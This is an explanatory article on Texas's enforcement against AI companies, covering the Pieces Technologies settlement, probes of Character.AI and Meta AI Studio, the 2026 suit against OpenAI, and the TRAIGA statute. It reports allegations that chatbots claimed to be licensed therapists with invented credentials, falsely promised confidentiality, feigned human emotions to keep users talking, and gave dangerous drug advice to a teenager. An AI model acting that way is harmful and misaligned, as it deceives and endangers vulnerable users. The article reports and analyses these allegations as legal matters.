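# Ken Paxton's AI enforcement in Texas and the state's Responsible AI Governance Act

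## How did Texas apply an existing consumer law to hospital AI?

Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general of Texas, began acting against artificial intelligence companies in 2024, before the state had a general law on AI. He used consumer-protection and privacy statutes, mainly the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices-Consumer Protection Act of 1973 (DTPA), which bans false, misleading or deceptive acts in trade. His office settled with a hospital software company in September 2024, later investigated several chatbot makers, and sued OpenAI in October 2026. The legislature also passed the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (TRAIGA), which took effect on January 1, 2026, and gave the same office almost exclusive power to enforce it.

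A state attorney general is the state's chief lawyer and can sue companies in the state's name. In Texas, the office's Consumer Protection Division handles consumer cases. On June 4, 2024, Paxton announced a new team within that division for privacy and technology cases. It had more than ten lawyers by March 2025, according to *Taking Stock of the Texas AG's New Focus on Privacy, Technology* (George and Newman, 2025), an overview by two partners at the law firm Haynes Boone. Paxton described it as the largest such unit in the country, according to Law360's *Takeaways From Texas AG's Novel AI Health Settlement* (2024). The team enforces the Deceptive Trade Practices Act (DTPA), the state's laws on biometric data and data brokers, and the Texas Data Privacy and Security Act (TDPSA), a general consumer privacy law that took effect in July 2024.

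The office changed its tactics too. George and Newman describe it announcing investigations in press releases before alleging anything in court, and using a "litigation first" strategy of filing public suits early instead of gathering evidence in private. Its leaders said they would probably keep filing outside Travis County, which contains Austin, because they think the county is biased against their cases.

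### A state case under the DTPA, step by step

The statute is in chapter 17 of the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*. It opens with a general ban on "false, misleading, or deceptive acts or practices" in any trade or commerce, followed by a list of 34 examples. The list includes turning back an odometer, but some examples can apply to software, such as claiming that a product has characteristics or benefits it lacks, or that it meets a standard of quality when it does not. The attorney general can bring a case under the general ban alone, even if the conduct is not on the list. The legislature also told courts to be guided, where possible, by how the Federal Trade Commission and federal courts interpret the equivalent federal ban.

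If the division believes that someone holds documents relevant to a possible violation, it can serve a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand them over, before anyone has filed a lawsuit and without a judge's approval. The demand must name the section of law at issue and describe the documents with reasonable specificity. A company that objects must go to court within 20 days or before the demand's deadline, whichever comes first. The division can also require written answers and question people under oath.

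The division must contact the company at least seven days before suing and tell it in general terms what it has allegedly done wrong. It can skip this step if it sees good cause to believe that the company would dodge service or destroy records, or that an emergency would cause irreparable harm. The notice doesn't give the company a right to fix the problem, so a company that stops the conduct after being contacted can still face the suit and an injunction. TRAIGA, by contrast, has a notice-and-cure rule, which requires the attorney general to give a company time to fix a violation before suing.

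The division can ask a court for restraining orders, injunctions, compensation for identifiable victims, and a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2140* lowered that maximum from $20,000 in 2019. If a company designed a practice to take money or property from someone aged 65 or over, the court can add up to $250,000. In setting the penalty, the judge or jury must consider, among other things, the seriousness of the violation, the company's history, and the amount needed to deter a repeat.

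The statute's definitions leave open what counts as one violation, and for a popular digital product that matters far more than the $10,000 maximum per violation. One misleading sentence on a website could be a single violation, or one for every customer who bought the product or every person who read the page. At the maximum rate, a million violations would come to $10 billion. No court would be likely to award that for one sentence, but a defendant deciding whether to settle has to consider where between those extremes a jury's verdict might fall.

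Many cases end without a trial, and the DTPA provides for this through an assurance of voluntary compliance. A company promises in writing how it will behave, and the division files the assurance with a district court for approval. The assurance does not count as an admission, but a later breach is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning that it suffices unless the company rebuts it. The division can also reopen the matter at any time.

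### Must anyone have believed the statement?

The most disputed question in these cases is what the state has to prove. In its 2025 petition against the game platform Roblox, the office asserted that it does not have to allege injuries when it seeks civil penalties. It takes the same view of reliance, which means acting on a statement because one believed it. On this reading, a company can break the law by making a false public claim even if no customer read it.

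The statute's text supports the office's position well. A consumer who sues under section 17.50 over a deceptive practice must show that the practice is one of the 34 on the list, that they relied on it to their detriment, and that it caused them damage. Section 17.47, which governs suits by the state, has none of those conditions. The state needs only reason to believe that someone is breaking the law and that a case would be in the public interest. Since the legislature included reliance and damage in one section and left them out of the other, the natural inference is that it intended the difference.

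Bracewell and Syed (2026), defense lawyers whose firm represented Google against Texas, argue in *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* that this approach exposes everything a company has ever published to scrutiny, however old, obscure or subjective. Their example is the Roblox petition, which draws on a 2009 blog post, a 2013 magazine interview and a 2019 panel discussion. They also complain that the state can seek penalties unconnected to the number of people affected, and that it often files in small rural counties. It brought the Roblox case in King County, which has about 265 residents. They write for companies that Texas may sue next, so they present one side. Still, their worry about old and vague statements seems fair. A reliance requirement would screen out lawsuits over statements that nobody took seriously. Without one, the attorney general decides whether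 such lawsuits serve the public interest.

So far, companies have had more success on procedure than on the meaning of deception. Bracewell and Syed list the results:

- In January 2025 a state appeals court sided with Google in a DTPA case, because employees had directed the disputed statements from outside Texas. The parties later settled.
- TikTok won the transfer of its cases from Galveston to Travis County, having argued that the mere presence of users in a county was not enough to sue there.
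- Texas dropped its suit against the television maker LG in December 2025, after a hearing on whether the court had jurisdiction but before a ruling.
- Judges refused emergency orders without notice against Samsung and TCL, and granted one against Hisense.

TikTok has also argued that people who use a free app do not buy anything and so are not "consumers" under the act. In January 2026, an appeals court turned down its request for early intervention, and as of February the Texas Supreme Court had not ruled on the argument.

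Most defendants settle. Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion in 2024, and Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in 2025. Both cases combined DTPA claims with claims over biometric data, for which a separate statute allows penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so the settlements are a poor guide to what Texas could recover under the DTPA alone. But their size helps explain why a much smaller company might prefer to sign an assurance.

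### The Pieces Technologies case

Pieces Technologies grew out of Parkland, the Dallas public hospital system, where its founder, the physician Ruben Amarasingham, had developed models to help prevent readmissions. Its generative AI product reads a hospital patient's record and drafts a "working summary" for the staff. At Children's Health, a pediatric system in North Texas, the summary is about 100 words long and describes the patient's course in real time, according to Hospital Management. Doctors, nurses and case managers use the summaries to hand patients over to colleagues and plan discharges.

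The danger of such a tool is hallucination, which is output that is incorrect or misleading. If a summary lists an allergy the patient doesn't have or gives the wrong diagnosis, staff who have no time to reread the chart can pass the error from shift to shift. Pieces used a low error rate as a selling point, advertising a "critical hallucination rate" and a "severe hallucination rate" with the figures "<.001%" and "<1 per 100,000".

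On September 18, 2024, Paxton announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major Texas hospitals had been giving the company their patients' data in real time, according to the Texas Attorney General's press release (2024). The office described its central charge inconsistently, writing in one sentence that Pieces "made deceptive claims" about accuracy and in another only that the metrics were "likely inaccurate" and "may have deceived hospitals". The release does not include an alternative estimate of the error rate.

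Pieces signed an assurance of voluntary compliance with a five-year term. Hogan Lovells' *Texas AG uses consumer protection law*, a law firm's summary, and Law360 between them set out the promises:

- If Pieces advertises a metric for its generative AI products, it must clearly and conspicuously disclose what the metric means and how it calculated the figure.
- It may not make false, misleading or unsubstantiated claims about any feature, test or use of its products. This extends to the data and methods it uses to test, monitor and train them.
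- It must give every current and future customer documentation of harmful uses or misuses that it knows of or reasonably could know of. The documentation has to cover the type of data and models behind the product, its intended use, what staff need to know to use it properly, and its known limitations, including the risk that a wrong output injures a patient.
- It must answer any demand from the state to show that it is complying. Law360 describes this duty as indefinite, which is hard to reconcile with the five-year term.

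Pieces paid no fine and admitted no violation. A Dallas County district court entered an agreed final order on October 2, 2024, which George and Newman cite. No court determined how often the product hallucinated.

### What it would take to support the number

The two advertised rates, 0.001% and 1 in 100,000, are equal, so a hospital buyer who saw both was seeing the same claim twice. The labels "critical" and "severe" mean little without definitions.

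To show with 95% confidence that its true rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000, Pieces would need to check about 300,000 outputs and find no severe errors. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 100,000, the chance of finding none in *n* outputs would be (1 − 0.00001)^*n*, which falls to 5% when *n* reaches about 300,000. If the sample contained one severe error, Pieces would need to check about 474,000 outputs.

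The result depends on whether an output is a sentence or a whole summary. A rate per sentence is much easier to keep low, since each summary contains several sentences that could be wrong. The best evidence is an announcement by Pieces Technologies (2023), in which Amarasingham set a target of less than one error "in 1 million summaries generated". This suggests that an output is a whole summary, and so that the 300,000 refers to summaries.

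Pieces had produced enough summaries to sample. Dallas Innovates' *Irving's Pieces Technologies Launches 'Sculpted AI' for Health Systems* reported that the company had generated a million by August 2023 and, by its own count, more than two million later that year. Checking them is harder, because a reviewer has to compare each summary with the patient's record. At two minutes apiece, which is probably optimistic for a complicated case, 300,000 summaries would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of one person's working time. If reviewers caught only four severe errors in five, the sample would have to grow to 375,000. The software also kept changing, so a clean record for an earlier version would be weaker evidence about the current one.

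Pieces had people supervising its output, and it guaranteed its hallucination rate by contract. Public accounts of the case do not give the number of summaries that anyone checked in full. In the 2023 announcement, a hospital executive cited the low percentage of edits clinicians had made. A low edit rate is weak evidence about rare errors, since a busy doctor may leave a summary unedited without comparing it with the chart.

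The company's own figures also changed sharply within months. The August 2023 announcement gave a severe hallucination rate of less than 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. Later that year, Dallas Innovates reported the company's claim that the rate was "under 0.001%", a hundred times lower. The product may have improved that much, and Amarasingham had said that the error rate was falling rapidly. The change could also be a units error, because the August announcement also gave the rate as "<.001" without a percent sign, and adding one produces the later figure. The public evidence does not show which explanation is correct. Across two million summaries, a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean about 2,000 severe errors, while a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean about 20.

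### The company's reply

Pieces disputed the press release at once. In a statement printed in Legal Newsline's *AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (2024), it denied wrongdoing and said it had reported its hallucination rate accurately. It objected that the assurance did not mention the safety of its products and that there was no evidence of any risk to the public. Pieces told the HIPAA Journal that the rate was the "sole focus" of the assurance. It added that the attorney general's office could rescind the assurance, on request, after as little as a year.

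The release does suggest wrongdoing more strongly than a settlement without admission or penalty can support. But the company's claim that the assurance had nothing to do with safety is hard to reconcile with the assurance's terms, which require Pieces to warn customers about physical injury from inaccurate outputs. The company may have meant that the state's allegations, unlike the promises, concerned only the rates.

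Pieces pointed out that no industry-wide system existed for classifying hallucinations in hospital summaries by severity, and that it had spent several years building its own. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Gaudet-Blavignac and Lovis, 2026) still describes structured methods for assessing such risks as limited. Without an agreed standard to measure it against, the advertised rate is harder to call false, but it is also less informative to a buyer. A hospital cannot interpret "<1 per 100,000" without the vendor's definition of a severe error, and it needs to know whether the vendor counted errors before or after human reviewers corrected the text. The assurance requires disclosure of the definition and the method, which seems the right remedy whether or not the number was accurate.

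The settlement did not visibly hurt Pieces's business. MetroHealth, a hospital system in Cleveland, chose Pieces as a supplier in 2025 and noted that the company had recently published a framework for reporting safety and quality metrics. In September 2025, Smarter Technologies (2025) announced that it had bought Pieces and launched a new documentation product. There is no public sign that the state has rescinded the assurance or accused anyone of breaching it. If the assurance runs its full term, it will expire in the autumn of 2029.

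### Are hospitals consumers?

Pieces sold software to hospitals. The patients whose records the software summarized did not buy it and had little reason to read the company's advertising, which makes this an unusual case for a consumer-protection law.

Several limits keep large commercial disputes out of the DTPA. A business with assets of $25 million or more is not a "consumer" under the act, which would exclude most large private hospitals. A public hospital could still qualify, because the asset limit does not apply to the state and its subdivisions. The act also exempts claims over transactions worth more than $500,000, and over written contracts worth more than $100,000 if the buyer had its own lawyer in the negotiations. A large private hospital that felt misled by Pieces would therefore probably have had to sue under another law.

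The attorney general can get around these limits by using the general ban, which covers "any trade or commerce" and does not require the buyer to be a consumer. The statute defines trade to include anything "directly or indirectly affecting the people of this state", and patients whose doctors read the summaries easily fit that description. A defendant could answer that the legislature wrote the act to protect consumers, and that exemptions beginning "Nothing in this subchapter shall apply" should also bind the state. The state probably has the better argument about purpose, given the breadth of the ban, but the question of exemptions looks more open. Pieces settled, so no judge had to decide either question.

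Lawyers still took the settlement seriously. Hogan Lovells warned that regulators are closely watching AI in high-risk settings such as health care, even when the vendor sells only to businesses. Paxton's office has kept applying the DTPA to sales between businesses. In December 2025 it sued Epic Systems, which makes software for hospital records, mainly over competition, and added a DTPA claim about the company's advertising and its dealings with hospitals. Bracewell and Syed point out that the DTPA claim does not mention consumers.

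## What came of the investigations of Character.AI, Meta AI Studio and other AI companies?

Three months after its settlement with Pieces, which sells software to hospitals, Paxton's office turned its attention to chatbots that children use. It announced investigations involving AI products in December 2024, February 2025, August 2025 and May 2026, and sued OpenAI in October 2026. Little information about the investigations is public. The office does not have to announce when it closes an investigation, so a company can appear to be under investigation for years.

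### Character.AI and children's data

On December 12, 2024, Paxton announced investigations of Character.AI and fourteen other companies, including Reddit, Instagram and Discord. Character.AI lets people create chatbots with the personality of a film hero or a counselor, for example, and talk to them at length. Three days earlier, two Texas families had sued the company, alleging that its bots had encouraged a teenager to hurt himself and had sympathized with children who kill their parents. Paxton's inquiry was narrower, covering how the fifteen companies handle minors' privacy and safety under two data laws.

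The Securing Children Online through Parental Empowerment Act (SCOPE Act) bars digital services from sharing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission and requires them to give parents tools to manage the privacy settings on a child's account. The TDPSA adds notice and consent requirements for companies that collect minors' data. In its announcement, the Texas Attorney General's Office asserted that these protections extend to minors' interactions with AI products. That reading seems right, since neither law exempts conversations with software, and a child may tell a chatbot things he or she would never post on Instagram.

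Still, the two laws address the families' complaint poorly. A company could get a parent's consent for every use of a child's data and still run a bot that talks the child into self-harm. The SCOPE Act would have required companies to filter harmful content, but a federal judge blocked those requirements on free-speech grounds in August 2024, just before the act took effect. The TDPSA also gives companies 30 days after notice to fix a violation.

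Character.AI answered that it welcomed working with regulators and had already announced parental controls. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its bots. Texas may have contributed to that decision, but the company also faced private lawsuits and pressure from other regulators, so the state can't take much of the credit.

*Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026), an article from October 2026, lists technology companies that Paxton had sued or settled with over the previous year. The list names Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and Roblox, but not Character.AI. Because the list is incomplete, the omission is only weak evidence that the state had brought no case against Character.AI by then.

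The messaging platform Discord was also among the fifteen companies in the inquiry. Texas sued it on May 22, 2026, alleging that it falsely represented its platform as safe, according to Mealey's *Texas Sues Discord, Alleges Consumer Protection Law Violations Regarding Safety* (2026). Discord disputes the allegations, saying that it invests heavily in safety and that many of the changes Texas wants would involve trade-offs with privacy and users' autonomy. Texas Policy Research's *Texas Secures Discord Injunction as Child Safety Debate Grows* reports that the two sides agreed on a temporary injunction after two days of hearings. The inquiry may have contributed little to the suit, which came 17 months later and relied on the DTPA.

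### DeepSeek and the app stores

On February 14, 2025, Paxton announced an investigation of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose low-cost chatbot had become one of the most downloaded apps in the United States a few weeks earlier. He told DeepSeek that it was violating the TDPSA and accused it of serving the Chinese government's interest in Americans' data. He also questioned its claim that its model rivaled OpenAI's, an approach similar to the one he took in the Pieces case.

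Paxton also sent civil investigative demands to Google and Apple, asking for their analysis of the DeepSeek app and the documents DeepSeek had submitted to get into their app stores. This was probably more practical than pursuing DeepSeek directly, because a Texas order has little effect on a company in Hangzhou with few American assets. Google and Apple do a great deal of business in Texas and control how most people install the app.

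### Chatbots that claim to be therapists

The August 18, 2025 investigation dealt more directly with what chatbots say. It targeted Character.AI again, along with Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building custom chatbots, and relied mainly on the DTPA. Paxton's office alleged that bots on these platforms posed as mental health professionals, sometimes inventing qualifications. It also alleged that bots promised confidentiality although the terms of service let the companies log conversations and use them for advertising and product development.

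Meta replied that it labels its AIs clearly, warns users that the bots are not licensed professionals, and designs its models to send people to qualified help when appropriate. Character.AI said every chat includes a notice that the character is not a real person and that users should treat what it writes as fiction. The company adds another warning if a character's name includes a word such as "therapist" or "doctor".

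The confidentiality accusation looks easier to prove, because an investigator can compare a transcript with the terms of service and see whether they conflict. The accusation about fake therapists raises the question of whether a chatbot's claim to be licensed counts as a representation by the company. That question did not arise in the Pieces case, because Pieces had written its own advertising. On Character.AI, a member of the public may have designed the "therapist", and the model then made up the license during a conversation. Character.AI can argue that it never told anyone its bots were licensed. Texas can answer that the company built the system, profits from it and knew what it produced.

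Texas seems to have the better argument, at least once a company knows of the problem. Under federal case law on deceptive advertising, which Texas courts consult in DTPA cases, the test is the overall impression a seller creates, and a general notice often fails to correct a specific false claim. A 13-year-old who asks a bot whether it is a real psychologist and is told yes may well believe that answer over the notice at the edge of the screen. But an adult who builds a comic Sigmund Freud bot and chats with it has not been deceived, so the state would need to examine particular conversations.

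### Meta's glasses

In May 2026 Paxton opened an investigation of Meta's AI-powered smart glasses. *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that within days of this he also sued Netflix, Discord, and Meta together with its messaging service WhatsApp. The glasses have a camera and microphones, so they can record bystanders who have never agreed to Meta's terms and may not notice the filming. Chatbots on phones mostly avoid this problem. Like the patients in the Pieces case, bystanders buy nothing, but the DTPA may still cover them.

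### The suit against OpenAI

On October 23, 2026, Texas sued several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman, in a district court in Collin County, north of Dallas. The petition has two counts, one under the DTPA and one under the SCOPE Act, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT Safety and Minors' Access* (2026). Neither count relies on TRAIGA, although that law had been in force for almost ten months and bans AI built to encourage self-harm. Texas had already sued Snap, the maker of Snapchat, under the same two laws in the same county, as Bloomberg Government's *Snap Hit With Texas AG Suit Over Addictiveness, Teen Safety* reported.

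Under the DTPA, Texas alleges that OpenAI:

- failed to warn people of ChatGPT's dangers;
- offered content unsuitable for children without adequate age checks;
- advertised the product as reliable when it is not;
- presented it as safe when it promotes self-harm;
- let it pass itself off as having human emotions, to win users' trust and keep them talking.

The complaint about reliability extends the Pieces theory from one hospital tool to ChatGPT, where it may be harder to win. Pieces had published a number, which a court could have checked. "Safe" and "reliable" are vaguer, and courts often treat vague boasts as mere sales talk. Texas will do better if it can find specific promises, such as a statement that ChatGPT handles a certain kind of conversation in a certain way, and show that it often doesn't.

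Texas also alleges that a Texas teenager died in 2025 after ChatGPT advised him that he could safely combine Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. It alleges that a student at Florida State University asked ChatGPT questions before a shooting that killed two people and injured six. It also links extensive conversations with ChatGPT to a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in which the attacker killed nine people. Bot Mutiny notes that Texas took some of these accounts from other people's lawsuits and from news reports.

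If the office is right that it doesn't need to show injury, it doesn't have to prove that ChatGPT caused any of these deaths. The deaths may still help show that safety claims were false, and they could raise the penalty. But a handful of cases alone can't show how often the safeguards fail. Texas would need OpenAI's internal data to determine that, and it can demand the data through the suit.

In its SCOPE Act count, Texas alleges that the free version of ChatGPT has no age check and that the paid version asks for an age without verifying it. It also alleges that OpenAI does not verify who a child's parents are or give them the tools the act requires, such as a way to limit the sale of the child's information. A breach of the act counts as a deceptive practice, so the same penalties apply.

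OpenAI can point to its parental controls, and it told reporters after an earlier group of state lawsuits that it had built industry-leading protections for different ages. The act's parental duties also apply only to users whom a company knows to be minors. Texas can reply that the act requires a service to ask users their age when they open an account, and that a company shouldn't benefit from not asking. The outcome of this count may therefore depend on facts about sign-up screens, which makes it a safer claim for the state than the one about human emotions.

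### What Texas wants the court to order

Texas is asking for up to $10,000 per DTPA violation, the surrender of gains, attorneys' fees and a jury trial. It says it seeks more than $1 million, which is a standard category in Texas pleadings and not an estimate. The state also wants to hold Altman personally liable, which *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026) calls an unusual move.

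The requested injunction would change OpenAI's business more than most penalties could. It would bar the company from offering ChatGPT to minors in Texas and stop the chatbot from giving tips on suicide, eating disorders and violence. It would also bar OpenAI from releasing any new model to Texas users until a court-approved independent evaluator had reviewed the model's safeguards and agreed to the release.

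That last request amounts to a licensing system for one company, run by a county judge under a 1973 law on deceptive trade. If OpenAI has repeatedly misled the public about safety, a promise to be more honest may not be enough, and outside review would make its next claims more trustworthy. But the order would also hold back models that OpenAI had not yet made any claims about, and no statute sets the standard that the evaluator would apply. OpenAI's competitors could keep releasing models in Texas without review, and some users would switch to them.

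OpenAI pointed to this weakness in its response. A spokesperson told Smalley that the company works with experts to improve ChatGPT and reduce its risks, and that it wants to work with states on policies covering "the entire AI industry - not just one company". This position is convenient for a defendant and doesn't address whether OpenAI deceived anyone, but it is a good point about the remedy. A judge who found deception would more likely order OpenAI to correct its claims and fix its age checks than appoint a gatekeeper for its models. The request for a gatekeeper may be more useful to Texas as something to give up in a settlement.

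The defendants will probably contest jurisdiction before the facts. OpenAI, which is based in San Francisco, could argue, as Google did, that its employees directed the disputed statements from outside Texas. Altman's argument would be stronger, because Texas would have to connect him personally to the state. Moving the case to federal court would be difficult. Both counts rest on state law, and a state suing in its own name is not a citizen of any state, which rules out the usual route for disputes between parties from different states.

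### How Florida's case differs

Florida had sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. The Florida Attorney General's Office described the case as the first such suit by a state (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). Like Texas, Florida is seeking an injunction, the surrender of gains, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. But its complaint runs to more than 80 pages and ten counts. The counts include negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, as well as deceptive trade practices (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026).

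Florida's broader approach lets it argue directly that ChatGPT is a dangerous product, even if OpenAI never lied about it. But negligence and strict liability generally require proof that the product caused harm, which is hard to establish when a person in crisis has talked to a chatbot for months. Texas has avoided most of that problem by focusing on what OpenAI told the public. But because its case depends on showing deception, an honest warning label could remove much of its claim without making the product any safer.

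### Did Paxton spare Elon Musk?

Paxton filed the suit eleven days before the election, when he was the Republican nominee in a close race for the U.S. Senate. Elon Musk was financing much of the effort to elect him. Musk also owns Grok, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT and had drawn criticism for letting people make fake pornographic images from photographs, including photographs of children. California's attorney general opened an investigation. Klibanoff reported that, as of October 23, Texas had taken no action against Musk.

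The state's choice of lawyers added to the suspicion. Texas hired outside counsel, including Ashley Keller, who has worked on many of Paxton's technology suits, and Tony Buzbee, who defended Paxton in his 2023 impeachment. States often hire private firms to sue large companies because their own staff can't match the defense. But hiring Paxton's former personal lawyer invites doubt, and if the firms take a share of the proceeds, they have a reason to care more about a large payment than a safer product.

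Paxton said he sued because of the harm to Texans. His office blamed OpenAI's "insatiable quest to win the AI arms race" and alleged that the company knew of ChatGPT's dangers. Other governments' actions support the idea that there was a real case. Eight states, including Iowa, Arizona and Montana, had filed their own suits against OpenAI on October 14, alleging that ChatGPT coached children to harm themselves, and British Columbia sued over Tumbler Ridge. Paxton had also been pursuing technology companies long before the Senate campaign.

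Favoritism is a weak explanation for Texas's suit against OpenAI, but a considerably stronger one for its decision to leave Grok alone. Fake sexual images of children are at least as serious as a chatbot that pretends to be a therapist, and Paxton's office had opened investigations over less serious conduct. There could be an innocent reason, such as an unannounced inquiry, but Paxton tends to announce inquiries early, which makes that less likely.

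The charge of selective enforcement probably won't help OpenAI in court. Texas judges require a defendant to show that the state singled it out for a forbidden reason, such as race, religion or the exercise of a constitutional right. A donor's commercial interest does not obviously qualify. The damage is mostly to public trust, and it results from giving one elected official so much freedom to choose whom to sue.

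### A Democrat inherits the cases

Paxton lost the Senate race to Democrat James Talarico, according to CBS News' *James Talarico wins Texas 2026 Senate election, flipping seat for Democrats* (2026). In the same election, Nathan Johnson, a Democratic state senator and corporate litigator from Dallas, won the race for attorney general by more than five percentage points. He takes office in January 2027.

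Johnson intends to review all of Paxton's lawsuits and has signaled that he will not continue some of the more controversial ones (Klibanoff, Runnels and colleagues, 2026, *Paxton dropping suits as he prepares to leave office*). Paxton's office has already begun dropping cases, almost two dozen by December 1. *Attorney General-elect Nathan Johnson says he'll scrutinize Paxton's tenure* (2026), an interview republished by The Gilmer Mirror, names dropped suits against a Muslim civil rights organization, a Latino voting group, a Catholic charity for migrants, and doctors accused of mailing abortion pills. Johnson called these suits "political stunts".

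Johnson seems more likely to keep the OpenAI suit than to abandon it, because he lists consumer protection among his most urgent priorities and thinks Paxton neglected it, and because suing OpenAI over child safety is popular with officials of both parties. He could still change the suit a great deal by replacing the outside lawyers, dropping the claim against Altman, or giving up the court-approved evaluator in return for age verification and better parental controls. He will also take over any investigations of Character.AI, DeepSeek and Meta that remain open, and he could start one into Grok.

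## What does TRAIGA forbid, and what does it add to the older laws?

Johnson will also inherit the power to enforce TRAIGA, which Paxton's office left out of its suit against OpenAI. Most of the act's bans apply only if someone meant to cause the harm, and a company that fixes a violation within 60 days of a warning owes no penalty.

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* covers anyone who does business or advertises in Texas, makes a product or service that Texans use, or develops or deploys an AI system in the state. It sets no minimum company size, so a two-person startup has the same duties as OpenAI. It also defines an AI system broadly, as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as content or decisions, that can influence its surroundings. That includes chatbots and résumé filters. The rules are in Chapter 552 of the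 Business and Commerce Code.

| Rule | Who must follow it | State of mind required |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people about the use of AI | Government agencies and health care providers | None |
| No encouraging self-harm, violence or crime | Everyone | Intentional aim |
| No social scoring | Government only | Intent to assign a score |
| No unlawful biometric identification | Government, plus anyone who breaks the older biometric law | For government, the purpose of identifying a specific person |
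| No infringing constitutional rights | Everyone | Sole intent |
| No unlawful discrimination | Everyone, with exceptions for insurers and banks | Intent to discriminate |
| No child sexual abuse imagery or illegal sexual deepfakes | Everyone | Sole intent |
| No sexual text chats by a bot posing as a child | Everyone | Intentional development or distribution |

### Disclosure

A government agency must tell consumers that they are interacting with an AI system, before or at the time of the interaction, even if this is obvious. The notice must be clear and in plain language, but the agency can put it behind a link, where many people will miss it. State agencies may not have to give the notice at all, because another section of the act frees them from any duty to act for which the legislature has not specifically appropriated money.

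Private chatbot companies have no such duty, but health care providers do. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright, in its guide *The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, interprets the act as requiring providers to tell patients when they will use AI in connection with their treatment. The legislature probably meant that, but the wording is loose. Providers must give the same disclosure as agencies, that the consumer "is interacting with" an AI system, and a patient whose doctor reads a Pieces summary never interacts with the software. A cautious hospital would disclose anyway, since a line in the admission papers is easy to add. Providers must make the disclosure by the day treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

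### The rules for government

Social scoring means rating people by their behavior or personal characteristics and treating them better or worse as a result. A Texas government entity may not use AI for this if the score could lead to unfavorable treatment in an unrelated context, treatment out of proportion to the behavior, or a violation of a legal right. A city that used residents' social media posts to decide who gets a building permit would break the rule.

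The biometric rule bars the government from using AI to identify a specific person from biometric data, or from images gathered online, without that person's consent. But it applies only if the gathering would infringe a right the person already has under the constitution or another law, so it adds a penalty more than a new limit on surveillance.

Both bans exempt public universities and hospital districts, such as the one that runs Parkland in Dallas. Enforcement may also be awkward, because the attorney general's office would have to act against state agencies it normally defends in court.

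The biometric section also affects private companies, because any violation of the state's older biometric law now violates TRAIGA too. But the legislature also loosened the older law by letting companies use fingerprints, voiceprints or face geometry to develop and train AI without consent, unless someone uses the system to identify a specific individual. That exception would probably not have helped Meta, whose 2024 settlement concerned facial recognition. The legislature also tightened the rule on consent, so a photograph on the internet does not count as consent unless the person in it made the photograph public.

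### Intent and "sole intent"

The ban on encouraging self-harm, violence or crime applies to anyone who develops or deploys a system "in a manner that intentionally aims" at that result. This refers to the company's intent, not any intent the model appears to have. The Texas chapter of Chambers' legal guide *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), written by the law firm Sidley Austin, interprets the act's bans as covering deliberate uses and design choices. Under that interpretation, the state can't win just by showing that a general-purpose tool produced the harm.

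"Sole intent" is even harder to prove, because a single legitimate purpose disproves it. It is difficult, for example, to think of a realistic defendant under the constitutional rule. The U.S. Constitution mostly restrains governments, so private companies can seldom violate it, and a police department that deploys an intrusive system will nearly always have some other aim, such as catching criminals.

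The same condition weakens the rule on sexual images. The rule covers a website that exists only to make illegal deepfakes, but almost certainly not an image generator with many other uses, such as Grok, however many illegal images its users make. Other Texas laws cover some of these cases. For example, a 2025 statute makes it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute intimate deepfakes without consent.

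The rule on sexual conversations is stronger. It forbids intentionally developing or distributing a system that holds such conversations in text while imitating a child under 18, and it doesn't require this to be the system's only purpose. The developer of a companion app that deliberately offered such characters among thousands of harmless ones could therefore be liable. But the rule depends on the character's age, so a bot playing an adult could have the same conversation with a 13-year-old without breaking it.

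### Why unequal results do not prove discrimination

TRAIGA forbids developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a class that civil rights law protects, such as people of a certain race, sex, age or religion. Under the act, a disparate impact, or a difference in results between groups, is "not sufficient by itself" to prove that intent.

Suppose a hiring tool accepts 60% of male applicants and 30% of female applicants. Its developer may have wanted that result, or the tool may have learned it from the records of a company that used to hire mostly men. The numbers would be the same either way, so they can't show what the developer intended. The state would need other evidence, such as internal emails or a design choice that is hard to explain innocently. The words "by itself" still allow the state to use the numbers as part of its case.

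The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* reports testimony that unchecked AI may "inadvertently" perpetuate bias, but this rule does not address inadvertent bias. Chambers contrasts it with New York City's Local Law 144, which imposes duties on employers that use automated hiring tools without requiring proof of intent. Texas employers can still be liable for disparate impact under other laws, because the limit applies only to this section of TRAIGA. The section covers only discrimination that is already illegal, so it mainly gives the attorney general another way to pursue it. It exempts insurers that follow their industry's rules and deems federally insured banks compliant if they follow theirs.

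### How the state enforces the act

The attorney general must run an online complaint form for consumers, and a complaint made through it allows the office to issue a civil investigative demand. Read literally, the act gives the office no power to issue a demand without such a complaint. This requirement is easy to meet, since a single complaint is enough, and the office can use its separate DTPA powers if it suspects deception.

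The demand can ask for:

- the system's purpose and intended use;
- the type of data used to train it, and its inputs and outputs;
- the metrics the company uses to evaluate it, and its known limitations;
- the monitoring and safeguards in place after release;
- any other document reasonably necessary to the investigation.

Most of the descriptions only need to be "high-level", and companies have no general duty to prepare them in advance. Still, a request for metrics and known limitations would have been very useful in the Pieces case.

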